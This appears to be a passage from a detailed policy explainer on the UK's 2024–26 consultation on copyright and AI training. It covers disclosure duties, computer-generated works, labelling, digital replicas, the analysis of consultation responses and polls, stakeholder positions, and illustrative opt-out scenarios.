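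Some respondents proposed a two-tier compromise. Developers would publish a list of the databases they had used, but give details of individual works only to right holders checking for a specific breach. Respondents compared the second tier to a subject access request, which people use under data protection law to find out what information an organisation holds about them.

Suppose a novelist reads in a developer's public list that the developer trained a model on a collection of e-books. She writes to the company with the titles of her four novels and evidence that she owns the rights. The company searches its records and tells her that it downloaded two of the novels in March 2023 and used both to train a named model. She can then ask for payment or take the reply to a lawyer. If the company had licensed the books from her publisher, it would tell her that instead, and she could check her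 contract.

This would answer much of the developers' objection about cost. The company would not have to work out who owned billions of items, because the novelist would supply her titles and proof of ownership. The company would also keep most of its selection secret. Searching for a known novel is fairly simple if the company has kept its files or a good index. Finding a cropped copy of the fox picture would require the same kind of fingerprinting as a register of opted-out works.

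The company could also give a wrong answer. In a California copyright case against it, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that it had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had lawyers and a court to press Meta for more. A novelist who received a two-line reply would have neither, so the second tier would need compulsory record keeping and a penalty for false answers.

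California has considered a similar disclosure duty. As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to notify them or give them a list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that in December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel told California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset.

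The transparency working group reached no consensus on how much detail to require from developers. Some members, particularly from the creative industries, wanted developers to keep detailed records that right holders could consult when necessary. Others thought this would be too burdensome for small developers.

### Does disclosure need an exception?

The government had promised not to introduce the exception without transparency requirements for developers. The consultation document did not make those requirements depend on the exception, but the minister Chris Bryant told MPs that the parts of the package were "contingent upon each other". Creative organisations generally replied that developers should have to disclose their sources under existing copyright law, and in 2025 peers tried to legislate for that separately.

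The government's own reasoning mostly supports them. It wanted transparency because right holders cannot enforce their rights without it, which was already true under existing law. Disclosure duties were also part of option 1, which contained no new exception. California passed a disclosure law, AB 2013, even though it could not have offered developers a copyright exception in return, because copyright is a matter for federal law in the United States.

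A better argument for linking the disclosure duty to the exception is about incentives. Without the exception, a start-up that had copied works in the UK without a licence would have to publish evidence against itself. With it, the start-up could disclose lawful copying without inviting a claim, so it might be more honest and less tempted to leave. Creative organisations could fairly answer that exposing infringement is one of the purposes of disclosure. But if Parliament had introduced the duty on its own, it would have had to expect more evasion and pay for stronger enforcement.

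A standalone duty would also have done less for British creators than some of them hoped. If an American company disclosed that it had copied the fox picture onto servers in the United States, the illustrator could use that as evidence in a licensing negotiation or an American lawsuit, but she would still have no claim under UK law over that copying.

Of the transparency measures ministers listed, only proof of compliance with rights reservations depends on an opt-out exception, because a reservation has no special legal role without one. Developers could name datasets, identify crawlers, keep records and answer requests under any of the consultation's four options. By March 2026 the government had in effect separated transparency from the exception. It no longer preferred the exception but still proposed to work with industry on best practice for input transparency, without committing to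 a legal duty.

The exception would have made detailed disclosure more necessary. Under existing law, if the illustrator learns that a company copied her fox picture in the UK to train a commercial model, she mainly needs to know whether it had a licence. Under option 3, she would also need to know which copy it took and when, because the gallery's page might have had no reservation in January but one by June. She could not learn this from either OpenAI's European summary or its Californian one.

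## What did the consultation ask about works made by AI, labels and digital replicas?

The last 18 of the consultation's 47 questions concerned what AI models produce. Ministers asked whether copyright should protect works with no human author, whether AI companies should label their output, and whether people needed more protection from imitations of their voice or face. They leaned towards a particular change in the law only on the first of these subjects.

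### Copyright without a human author

Section 9(3) of the CDPA covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The section treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the UK Government thinks this will usually be the person who wrote the prompt. So if someone types "a fox in a raincoat" into an image generator and gets a picture that doesn't copy anyone else's drawing, they probably have copyright in it for 50 years.

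Lord Young of Graffham, then trade and industry secretary, told Parliament that the 1988 legislation was the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with AI. Ministers wanted people to invest in AI systems with confidence. They also wanted to protect weather maps and statistical data, which copyright did not clearly cover at the time. The government now doubts both reasons. A separate database right from the 1990s probably covers much of the weather data, and anyone can generate pictures and text in bulk at very little cost.

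Section 9(3) also has a logical problem. It applies only to original works, and under the modern test an original work must be its "author's own intellectual creation" and show the author's "personal touch". A work without a human author can hardly meet that test, and some critics doubt that the section could ever apply. The government thought a court was unlikely to rule that it never could, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but no case has settled what originality means for a work made by a machine.

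Ministers offered three options: keep the section, clarify it or repeal it. They might clarify it by dropping the originality requirement, or by counting a machine's work as original if an identical human work would have been. They were "minded to reject" keeping the section as drafted, and preferred repeal unless the consultation produced enough evidence of its benefits. In the 2021 consultation, some respondents said they used the section, but none gave specific evidence.

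That test was harder to pass than it looks, because a company can benefit from section 9(3) without registering anything or keeping figures. A lack of evidence therefore only modestly supports repeal. The comparison with other countries is more persuasive. The United States, China and most EU countries have no equivalent, yet the United States and China both attract more AI investment than the UK. Those two countries differ from the UK in many other ways, but their AI industries have grown without this protection.

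Repeal would let anyone copy the stranger's fox, unless the stranger had made enough creative choices to count as its human author. The illustrator would keep her copyright if she used an AI tool to edit her own drawing, because the creative expression would still be hers. AI-generated recordings and films would keep their protection, since UK law protects recordings of any sound, even birdsong. A company could sue someone who copied its AI-generated recording, but it might not be able to stop a band from playing the same tune.

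The harder cases involve people who spend hours refining prompts. In *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun*, a Chinese court protected an AI-generated image because the claimant had used prompts to determine some of its details. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, but it requires a human contribution. British users can avoid much of this argument because, under section 9(3), a picture without a human author may still qualify as computer-generated. Without the section, they would have to show that they had made creative choices.

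Fewer than half of the consultation's respondents answered these questions. Of those who did so in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. Many feared that AI works would flood the market, and argued that removing copyright from those works would spare people from competing with them. Repeal would do less than that, because companies could still generate and sell as many pictures as they liked. They would only lose the right to sue others for copying them. A publisher that wants exclusive rights in a book cover would have more reason to hire an illustrator, but a business that only wants a cheap picture would not.

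AI companies hardly defended the section. OpenAI said repeal would not affect it, because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". Some creators wanted a share of the rights in works from models trained on their material, which would require identifying whose material had contributed. Others suggested a much shorter term of protection, generally between two and ten years.

About a third of respondents answered a question on how repeal would affect their organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The most common written comment was that repeal would cause confusion and reform might be better. Some artists may have taken "computer-generated" to include work they make themselves on a computer, but that is a guess.

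In March 2026 the UK government found "minimal evidence" that anyone actively used the protection and proposed to remove it, while continuing to monitor its use. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm RPC, describes repeal as still the preferred option. *Opted out* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, expected more information-gathering before any repeal, and Mishcon de Reya's *GenAI & IP* says existing copyright law continues to apply for now.

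### Outputs that copy someone's work

Ministers saw less need for change where an AI model reproduces a protected work. Both the user and the AI company may be liable for an infringing output. The UK Government called this framework "reasonably clear".

In the online survey, 41% of respondents said the current approach to liability did not allow effective enforcement and 3% said it did. The rest did not answer. Many wanted both users and developers to be liable, but developers more so. This view largely followed the wording of the most common campaign response. When the government asked how AI companies should avoid infringing outputs, the most common suggestion was to avoid infringing training data. Others suggested checking prompts and outputs. In March 2026 the government said the existing enforcement framework was effective but proposed further work to make it accessible.

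### Labels

An AI company can put a visible mark on a picture, hide a watermark in it or record its origin in the file's metadata. UK law does not regulate such labels. The government thought labels would help people make informed choices, such as whether to listen to an AI-generated song. It also thought regulation might be needed to make labelling consistent.

The vast majority of those who answered wanted labels on wholly AI-generated content. Respondents disagreed about work a person makes with some help from AI. Adobe wanted automatic labels for wholly generated content, but thought people who only edit with AI should be able to choose whether to label their work. The Association of Photographers feared that a label would make a retouched photograph look AI-generated. Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, wanted labels only where there was "a tangible risk of harm",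 since its members use AI for jobs such as changing background colours.

The distinction makes sense but is hard to automate. Software can record that the illustrator used a generative tool, but it cannot easily detect whether she drew the fox and generated the rain or the reverse. Requiring a label whenever such a tool was used would label too much, while users asked to disclose what they generated may have good reason to keep quiet. Repealing section 9(3) would give them another reason, because labelling a picture "wholly AI-generated" would come close to admitting that it had no copyright.

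Text is even harder to label. OpenAI said it had developed solutions for images, audio and video, but knew of no method for text that was accurate and that bad actors could not get round, for instance by having another model reword the text. A duty to label text would therefore mostly bind people willing to comply.

Most respondents, particularly in the creative industries, wanted some form of regulation. Other countries already had rules:

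- The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, with an exemption for tools that assist with standard editing. It also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it.
- California's law applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors and requires their providers to offer free detection tools.
- China requires both visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata.

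The UK government proposed to explore good practice on labelling with industry and did not propose a legal duty to label. It hopes companies will apply the same labels everywhere, which may benefit British users.

The government also planned a taskforce on labelling and an interim report in autumn 2026. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, what progress he had made in setting up the taskforce and whether he still expected the report that autumn.

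### Voices and faces

The consultation document defines digital replicas as images, videos and audio recordings that realistically replicate a person's voice or appearance. *Heart On My Sleeve*, a song released in April 2023 with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, drew more than nine million views and streams before it was removed. Warner Music and Sony Music reported several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists on streaming services. The companies had sent takedown notices, with mixed success.

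UK law gives people no general right over their own image or voice. Suppose an advertiser clones the voice of a little-known audiobook narrator and has it read a new script. Several laws might help her, but each has a gap:

- **Copyright** protects the recordings of her audiobooks, which the producer usually owns, but not her voice. The advert infringes only if it reproduces a substantial part of a protected work.
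- **Performers' rights** cover recordings of her performances. She never performed the new script.
- **Trade mark law** might let her register a distinctive sound clip, but the protection would depend on the words in the clip.
- **Passing off**, a claim against businesses that misrepresent their goods as someone else's, requires her to have goodwill or a reputation. She must also show that the advert is likely to mislead consumers and that it has damaged her.
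- **Data protection law** gives her rights over personal data, but respondents said it was difficult to enforce.

A star might succeed with a passing off claim, though no UK court has tested one involving a digital replica. It is also unclear whether the claim would succeed if the advertiser labelled the voice as AI-generated, so a label could protect listeners from being fooled but leave the narrator worse off.

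If the advertiser copied her audiobooks in the UK to make the clone, that copying may have infringed copyright, but the producer would normally have to sue. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, similarly says in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that someone who uses an actor's voice for a deepfake has probably infringed "someone's IP rights", but perhaps not the actor's.

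The UK Government suggested that letting people reserve their rights in training material might also help them control digital replicas. Most of those who answered disagreed. In the case of an audiobook, the right holders would decide whether to reserve their rights, and they might prefer to license the recording. Even an effective reservation would only restrict mining of the recording, and would give the narrator no claim over a voice that sounded like hers.

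Many performers and their representatives wanted legislation to create a new right, but they disagreed about whether it should be transferable. Some performers wanted a right they could not sign away, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted a transferable one because it is easier to sell. The government had heard that performers often transfer their existing rights to producers, so the performers' concern had some basis. But even a complete ban on transfers need not stop an actor from licensing a replica for one film.

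Film producers and technology companies generally thought existing law was enough if properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned that even a narrow law could inhibit storytelling and parody. This is a serious objection to a broad right over any recognisable likeness, because such a right could cover a satirist's impression of a prime minister. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to realistic replicas, with exceptions for satire.

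Some visual artists wanted protection against people prompting AI for work "in the style of" a named person. That would be a much larger change, because copyright law is designed to leave style free for everyone to use.

Denmark, France and Germany have gone further than the UK, with statutory provisions on personality rights, according to Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026). Tennessee also extended its law on the commercial use of a person's identity to cover AI-generated content in March 2024. In March 2026 the UK government proposed to explore options including a new personality right for the general public as well as performers. The Lords committee had recommended new legal protection with safeguards for free expression, according to *AI, copyright and digital replicas* by the law firm Ashfords.

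In its reply to the Lords, the government promised to consult on digital replicas that summer, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. It did not do so, and Dinenage asked in October when the consultation would start.

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah announced a bill for 9 September to ban digital twins of people without their explicit consent. Her provisional definition of a digital twin went well beyond deepfakes to include the profiles that technology companies build to predict people's behaviour. She planned to use the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a bill but seldom produces a law.

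On 30 November Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors published a letter, organised by the performers' union Equity, calling for personality rights. Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed. Under its plan, professional performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, and everyone could object to unauthorised replicas. The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" is overstated, since making or sharing fake intimate images without consent is already a crime. Inquisitr reported that the culture department now expected to open its consultation before the end of the year.

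### Live sources and synthetic data

Questions 45 to 47 covered newer developments, and the government offered no options for them. It first asked whether the law was clear on AI products that use copyright works at inference, the stage when a trained model produces an answer. This includes retrieval-augmented generation, for example when a chatbot summarises that morning's news. A newspaper may care more about this than about training, because readers who get the summary may not visit its site.

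Competition regulation could also provide a remedy. In early 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, consulted on possible requirements for Google, including a duty to attribute the sources behind its AI search results. Attribution could send some readers back to the newspaper, but would not by itself get the newspaper paid.

The UK Government also asked how synthetic data, or computer-generated training material, might affect licensing. Suppose a company pays a publisher for permission to train a model on its books, then uses that model to generate millions of pages for training the next one. Unless those pages reproduce substantial parts of the books, the company may not need a second licence, so the publisher would want the first contract to cover synthetic data. If the first model was trained abroad on unlicensed books, the publisher would have no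 contract to rely on.

Section 9(3) may give the company copyright in pages that its model generated without a human author. If Parliament repealed the section, a competitor that obtained the pages might be free to train on them, although the database right could still protect the collection.

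## How did respondents divide?

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey platform, Citizen Space, and 1,410 by email. It had promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about eighty officials and analysts to do this, according to the UK Government's progress statement of December 2025.

For that statement, officials counted only the preferences of people who had used the online survey. For the March 2026 report, they also tried to record which option people had favoured by email. Subtracting one tally from the other gives a rough estimate for the emails alone:

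| Preferred option | Online only (December 2025) | Online and email (March 2026) | Email only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% | 31% (23–38%) |
| Option 0: no change | 7% | 10% | 32% (24–39%) |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% | 3% (0–11%) |
| Option 2 (broad exception) or no preference | 0.5% and 1.5% | 6% left over | 35% (19–51%) |

Option 1 had support in 81% of all 11,520 responses, or about 9,330, and in 88% of the 10,110 online responses, or about 8,900. The difference implies that about 430 emails, or 31% of them, supported it. The ranges in brackets allow for rounding in the official percentages. The estimate also assumes that officials did not revise the online count between December and March, and that the March percentages cover all the responses.

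The emails were much less one-sided than the survey. About 62% favoured option 1 or option 0, compared with 95% of survey responses. In December, officials had written that the emails generally reflected "these same sentiments", which seems right about the direction of opinion but not its strength. Most of the rest probably stated no preference that officials could record, because people writing emails didn't have to choose an option and the UK Government says option 2 had the least support.

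Support for option 3, the proposed opt-out exception, was about 3% on either count, or roughly 350 of 11,520 responses. About 50 online respondents chose option 2, a broad exception without an opt-out, which several of the world's largest AI companies wanted.

### What the tally can show

Anyone could respond to the consultation, and officials neither drew a sample nor weighted the answers to match the population, so the results are not equivalent to an opinion poll. People who expected to lose from the plan had more reason to write than people who were fairly content with it. The UK Government acknowledged that the result "partly reflects the large response" from individual creators and the creative industries.

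More than 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, were based on template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated. Officials recorded each one separately.

Template responses probably had little effect on the headline figure. Even if 3,000 of them came through the online survey and all chose option 1, which is close to the worst case, about 5,900 of the remaining 7,110 online responses would still favour that option. Excluding the templates would lower support for option 1 from 88% to 83% and raise support for option 3 from 3% to about 4%. People who copied a template may also agree with it fully. The fact that respondents chose whether to take part matters much more than their use of templates.

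The count also treats each submission as one response, however many people it represents. *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* says the British Copyright Council's members speak for more than 500,000 creators and performers, but the submission counts the same as a template sent by one illustrator. The Startup Coalition's response, on behalf of many young technology companies, also counts once.

Some press coverage ignored this. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said in its headline that "just 3 percent of the public" agreed with the government. The tally cannot support that claim because it covers only people who cared enough to respond. It is good evidence that the plan had very little support among them, and that organised creative workers overwhelmingly rejected it.

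Many of the 81% of respondents who chose option 1 were happy with copyright law as it stood, according to the UK Government. They mainly wanted help enforcing it, above all through disclosure by AI developers, rather than stricter law. Few asked for tighter limits on the existing exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research, often because respondents thought these were already narrow enough.

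The options pushed respondents who wanted existing copyright law plus a disclosure duty towards option 1. Option 0 meant doing nothing, which made option 1, with its transparency measures, the closest fit, even though its name promised to "strengthen copyright". Options 0 and 1 together took 91% of all responses, which is probably a better measure of how many respondents agreed that developers should need a licence, as they already did.

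Supporters of option 1 agreed much less about what else it should do. Some wanted UK copyright law to apply to models trained abroad before anyone could offer them in Britain. Others preferred to do this through regulation, or thought existing law already covered it. The tally does not distinguish between these groups.

### Campaigns and polls

The public campaign peaked as the consultation ended. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License* (2025) describes a protest in February 2025 by 1,000 UK musicians, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Imogen Heap, who released an album of near-silent recordings of empty studios. On 25 February, the closing day, national and regional newspapers carried the same "Make It Fair" cover. The covers put pressure on ministers but appeared too late to account for many of the responses.

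Several polls come closer to measuring public opinion, but they covered different questions, and the organisations that paid for them had an interest in the results.

YouGov surveyed 2,149 adults in Great Britain online on 7 and 8 November 2024 for Reset Tech, a technology policy campaign group, and weighted the results to represent the adult population. In the poll, 72% said AI companies should have to pay royalties to the creators of text, audio or video they train on, and 80% said companies should have to publish all the information they had used for training, according to CEPIC's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright* (2024). The coalition released the figures the day before the consultation opened.

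The publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned another YouGov survey, of 2,221 adults. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports that 67% backed making companies pay content creators for what the companies had used, and 9% said companies should not have to pay.

The technology industry got a different answer with a question about letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content", such as blogs and news articles. *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, reports a Freshwater Strategy poll in which supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points among all voters and by 37 among people who used AI. The announcement does not give the sample size or the share who were undecided, so the 14-point lead could mean 57% to 43% or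 40% to 26%.

These results are compatible, because a person can think both that AI should be able to learn from the open web and that its makers should pay for this. The YouGov questions mentioned payment, while the topic CCIA described was access. None of the three polls covered option 3, with its opt-out and disclosure duties, so nobody knows what most people would have thought of it. The polls suggest that the public sympathised with creators on payment, though the consultation's own figures can't prove it.

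Surveys of each side's own members show what those members wanted, but are less useful as a guide to public opinion. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for authors, surveyed 13,574 writers. Of these, 91% wanted developers to ask permission and 96% wanted payment, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. The society's chair, Tom Chatfield, concluded that writers "aren't against technological progress" and were ready to discuss solutions.

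On the other side of the debate, J L Partners conducted a survey for CCIA of 500 developers, investors and others working in UK AI. *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025) reports that 99% said AI development relied on mining publicly available data. This is unsurprising, and ministers cannot tell from it whether developers could manage if they had to pay for some of the data.

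### Creators and media companies

The British Copyright Council called option 3 "ineffective, unworkable and damaging". The Alliance for IP, UK Music, the Publishers Association, the News Media Association and the Motion Picture Association also rejected it, as did the Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators, photographers and others.

They mostly did not present this as opposition to AI. The Financial Times, which licenses its journalism to AI companies, told the Government that there was "no conflict between promoting AI innovation and upholding copyright". On this view, copyright gives publishers a reason to pay for new journalism, which developers need, so licensing benefits both. The Publishers Association cited a report that developers spent only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing, and concluded that this spending had plenty of room to grow. Many individuals,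 however, objected to AI development in general.

Companies and individuals also had different worries. Large publishers already had lawyers and catalogues to sell, and feared that an exception would undercut their prices. Other groups thought the existing law was worth defending, although it had not yet earned them much. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that even representative bodies struggled to engage AI firms, and that few existing deals had benefited individual creators. The Association of Independent Music reported that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent record labels.

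Many individuals sent the same template response, which said that small creators were "the least likely to reserve their rights" and the most vulnerable to competition from models trained on their work. The burden of opting out was the objection that creators of every kind shared.

Some right holders said they would prefer American fair use to a European opt-out. Developers cite fair use as a reason to train in the United States, but these right holders expected American courts to interpret it narrowly, particularly where a model's output competes with the works it was trained on. OpenAI wanted a more flexible law because it expected the courts to interpret fair use broadly. Both expectations depended on the outcome of the same lawsuits.

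### Developers who wanted no opt-out

Several of the developers that Option 3 was supposed to help did not support it either. In its *Response to UK copyright consultation*, OpenAI called for a broad exception "as described in Option Two" and said that Britain could become "the AI capital of Europe" if its rules were clear and competitive with those of other countries. Its full submission, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), credits the American approach with sustaining the US lead in earlier technologies and now in AI.

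OpenAI wanted something better than option 3, which it called "unworkable", according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation*. It pointed to "significant implementation challenges" in the EU, where the lack of clear technical standards had left developers unsure which opt-outs counted. It also argued that if opting out were easy, most copyright material could become unavailable, giving large companies that already held plenty of data an advantage over newcomers.

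Anthropic told the UK Government that option 2 was "consistent with copyright's purpose and function". It expected legal certainty to help developers build more advanced models in the UK, improve safety, reduce bias and encourage competition. The link to bias is plausible, because a model trained only on works whose owners have not opted out may be trained on an unrepresentative sample. But the same could happen under option 2, since publishers who could no longer opt out by law might put their work behind paywalls instead.

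The Startup Coalition said only option 2 would bring the UK closer to other countries "going for gold in the AI race". Its main concern was inequality between companies. Technology giants can pay for licences, keep a legal team and train wherever the rules suit them, while a small firm can do none of these things. That is a good reason to make data cheaper for small firms to use, but a weaker reason for option 2, which would have given the giants the same free access.

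OpenUK (2025), which represents people working on open-source software and other open technology, also preferred option 2. It compared the UK unfavourably with the United States and Singapore. It said a government review had called for more certainty in 2011, and called the delay since then "unacceptable".

These organisations cared more about competition with other countries than about compromise at home. Option 3 would have given developers in Britain more freedom than existing law did, but less than they believed they had in the United States. To a company that could choose between the two countries, the gap with the United States mattered more than the improvement on existing British law.

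### The few who backed an opt-out

Google was the best-known company to support the government's approach. It wanted an exception for mining "for any purpose" that let rights holders opt out, and a separate exception for commercial research. Press Gazette contrasts this with OpenAI's position and notes a caveat about excessive transparency. Google already let websites refuse some AI uses through robots.txt, so an opt-out built on that file would probably have changed its practice less than most.

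Other supporters accepted option 3 with varying enthusiasm, as the UK Government reports:

- The IP Federation, which speaks for innovative companies in many industries, wanted the exception "without delay".
- Some members of techUK called it the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. techUK thought several practical problems needed fixing first.
- The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, said a clearly defined exception with an opt-out could meet the government's objectives.
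- RELX thought the plan could "bridge the gap" between right holders and AI companies if it had the right safeguards. The company publishes research journals and also sells analytical tools, so it has interests on both sides.
- Adobe recognised that developers would find option 2 more attractive, but said the government also had to address creators' concerns. Its customers include a great many of those creators.

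Outside industry, Paul Keller, responding for the Open Future Foundation, answered "Yes" when asked whether option 3 was most likely to meet the government's objectives (Keller, 2025). He had long regarded the EU's rules as "a sensible balance" between copyright owners' interest in controlling some uses of their work and the interests of others. He has since worked on making opt-outs practical by helping to draft the IETF's vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use.

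Few respondents were enthusiastic about option 3, the proposed opt-out exception, and most of its supporters described it as a compromise or asked for changes. *Rebooting Copyright*, a policy paper from the Tony Blair Institute, offered some of the strongest support, calling the plan "a good start".

The technology sector was divided. Most of its responses favoured either option 3, the exception with an opt-out, or option 2, the broad exception, but officials did not publish how many chose each. Online, around 300 respondents from all sectors picked option 3 and around 50 picked option 2. If most of these respondents came from technology and research, only a minority preferred option 2 even in those sectors, although its supporters included the makers of some of the most widely used models.

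### Researchers and libraries

People who study copyright and AI did not side with the developers, though many of them mine data themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Forcing UK creatives to 'opt out' of AI training* (2025), published five days before the deadline, warns that the plan would stifle new talent. The university's experts thought its message to artists was that "tech industry profitability is more valuable than their creations". They worried most about people early in their careers, who lack both the skills and the money to manage an opt-out.

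RAi UK (2025), a research programme on responsible AI, shared that worry but also said that copyright without carefully balanced exceptions could favour large technology and media companies, because smaller ones would struggle to access material. It saw some benefit in matching EU law, since people working across borders would have one less set of rules to learn.

BILETA, an association of academics in law and technology, also rejected option 3. It expected the plan to be expensive to run, partly because one right holder might issue several opt-out statements for different uses. If a photographer allowed medical research but refused image generation, for example, somebody would have to record the difference and set a price for each use. BILETA could not see how the government's plan would handle this.

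Libraries and some researchers wanted to widen section 29A, the exception for non-commercial research, instead of adding a general commercial exception. *Copyright and AI* (2025), from the Glasgow centre CREATe, took a similar view and also proposed giving authors and performers a right to fair payment. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London told the government to support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" and not "look-alike essays … and images".

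Many researchers took a different position from the two main camps. A team that mines papers to look for a new drug does not compete with the people who wrote them, or at least not in the way an image generator competes with an illustrator. These researchers wanted ministers to treat the two cases differently, but option 3 put both under one rule.

### Must consent come first?

Many creators would have opposed option 3 however much the tools improved. UK Music told the Government that the option "undermines the permission-based principle of copyright: consent must be obtained, never assumed".

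The argument against the exception is that copyright gives owners the right to decide who may copy their work, and developers have to copy works to train a model. On this view, owners who say nothing have not agreed to the copying, especially if they have never heard of the opt-out, so an exception that treats silence as permission takes the decision away from them. Even a perfect opt-out register would only make it easier for them to take that decision back.

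The best reply is that copyright has never required consent for every use. A reviewer may quote a novel without asking the novelist, and section 29A lets non-commercial researchers mine articles they can already read, whether or not the publisher agrees. Parliament allowed these uses without owners' consent because it judged them valuable enough. On this view, option 3 creates another exception rather than assuming consent, and it lets owners opt out, which most exceptions don't.

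That shows "never" is wrong, but it does not justify option 3. A reviewer quotes only a few lines of a novel, and section 29A covers only non-commercial research. The new exception would have let a company copy whole works for profit and sell a product that might compete with them. Supporters of the exception need to show a public benefit large enough to justify overriding the owner's choice to that extent. In March 2026 the government itself described the evidence on benefits as "limited and uncertain".

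The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, instead said that the law should treat software analysis of lawfully acquired information the same as a person reading it. This argument is persuasive in the case of a laboratory that subscribes to a journal, because the laboratory has paid the publisher and a scientist could extract the same facts more slowly by hand. It is less persuasive in the case of an illustrator who put a picture on her website to attract work.

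The Tony Blair Institute argued that copyright should "co-evolve with technological change" and that people had greeted earlier technologies with similar alarm. It mentioned the printing press and the Statute of Anne, the first copyright act. But with that statute, in 1710, Parliament adapted the law to printing by requiring authors' permission to reproduce their books, so history does not show that new technology generally calls for weaker copyright.

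Much of the disagreement is about how the law should treat copyright owners who neither give permission nor object. For example, an amateur might have posted hundreds of photographs of fungi on a forum in 2009 and then lost interest. He would probably not mind if a developer used them to build an app that identifies mushrooms, but he would never answer a request, so the developer could not use them if the law required his permission. Allowing use unless the owner objects would solve that problem, but it would also let the developer use the work of an illustrator who would hate to have her drawings in a training set and does not know that she has to object.

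Requiring permission first would exclude material like the forum posts about fungi, whose writers may not mind its use but never gave permission. An opt-out would allow the use of drawings whose artists object but haven't opted out. Supporters of option 3, the opt-out exception, thought mostly about material like the forum posts, of which there is an enormous amount, while creators thought about the drawings. Most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey wanted some way to block AI crawlers but had never heard of robots.txt, so for professional artists at least, not opting out shouldn't be taken as a sign that they don't mind.

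Ministers' preferred plan, Option 3, was also hard to defend in principle. It let copyright owners refuse to have their work used for training, which is hard to justify if training is like reading and does them no harm. But it also required them to opt out, which is hard to justify if they are entitled to refuse. Because the plan mixed these two ideas, neither side could defend it as fair by its own principles.

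### Many reservations or few?

Creators and developers also opposed option 3 because of what they expected to happen, and they expected opposite things.

Creators predicted that few works would be reserved because owners would not know about the scheme, would find the tools too difficult, or would miss copies of their work on other people's sites. Several foundation model developers told the UK Government that the industry would find easy ways to opt out, that many owners would use them, and that the exception would therefore have little effect.

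Some invented numbers show why both could reasonably reject the same plan. Imagine 100 million pictures on the open web. Professionals made 10 million of them, and everyone else made 90 million. A British start-up needs 70 million pictures to train an image generator. The percentages below are made up too:

| | Few reservations | Many reservations | Only professionals reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of professional pictures reserved | 10% | 90% | 90% |
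| Share of other pictures reserved | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Professional pictures free to copy | 9.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Other pictures free to copy | 89.1 million | 36.0 million | 89.1 million |
| Total free to copy | 98.1 million | 37.0 million | 90.1 million |
| Shortfall against 70 million | None | 33.0 million | None |

If few owners reserve their rights, the start-up has more pictures than it needs and pays nobody. Suppose the owners of 8 million professional pictures would have refused if asked, but only 1 million of those pictures carry a reservation. Developers may then copy the other 7 million against their owners' wishes. A photographer who did opt out has little chance of selling a licence, because developers can still copy 9 million professional pictures for free. Creators were describing this outcome when they said the opt-out would turn into the broad exception.

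If many pictures are reserved, perhaps because picture platforms switch reservations on for all their users, the start-up can copy only 37 million pictures and has to license 33 million more. At an invented price of 10p each, the licences would cost £3.3 million, plus the cost of finding and negotiating with the owners. A large company could pay that or use pictures it already holds. As the developers feared, the start-up might give up, having gained very little from a change in the law that took years to arrive.

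The government hoped for something like the last column, where the start-up gets the volume it needs from people who don't mind and professionals keep 9 million pictures to sell. Even then, professionals would earn money only if developers wanted their pictures in particular. The start-up already has 90.1 million pictures, 20 million more than its target, so it would pay only for better quality or for subjects that amateurs rarely photograph.

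Developers feared that right holders would withdraw most works, and creators feared that most would be left unprotected. Both could happen for different kinds of work. News publishers, many of which already barred AI crawlers, might well have withdrawn most of their articles, while illustrators and small record labels left most of their work unprotected. The UK Government also expected small right holders to reserve fewer works than large ones if opting out was difficult. It set out both scenarios and concluded that nobody could say how many works would remain available.

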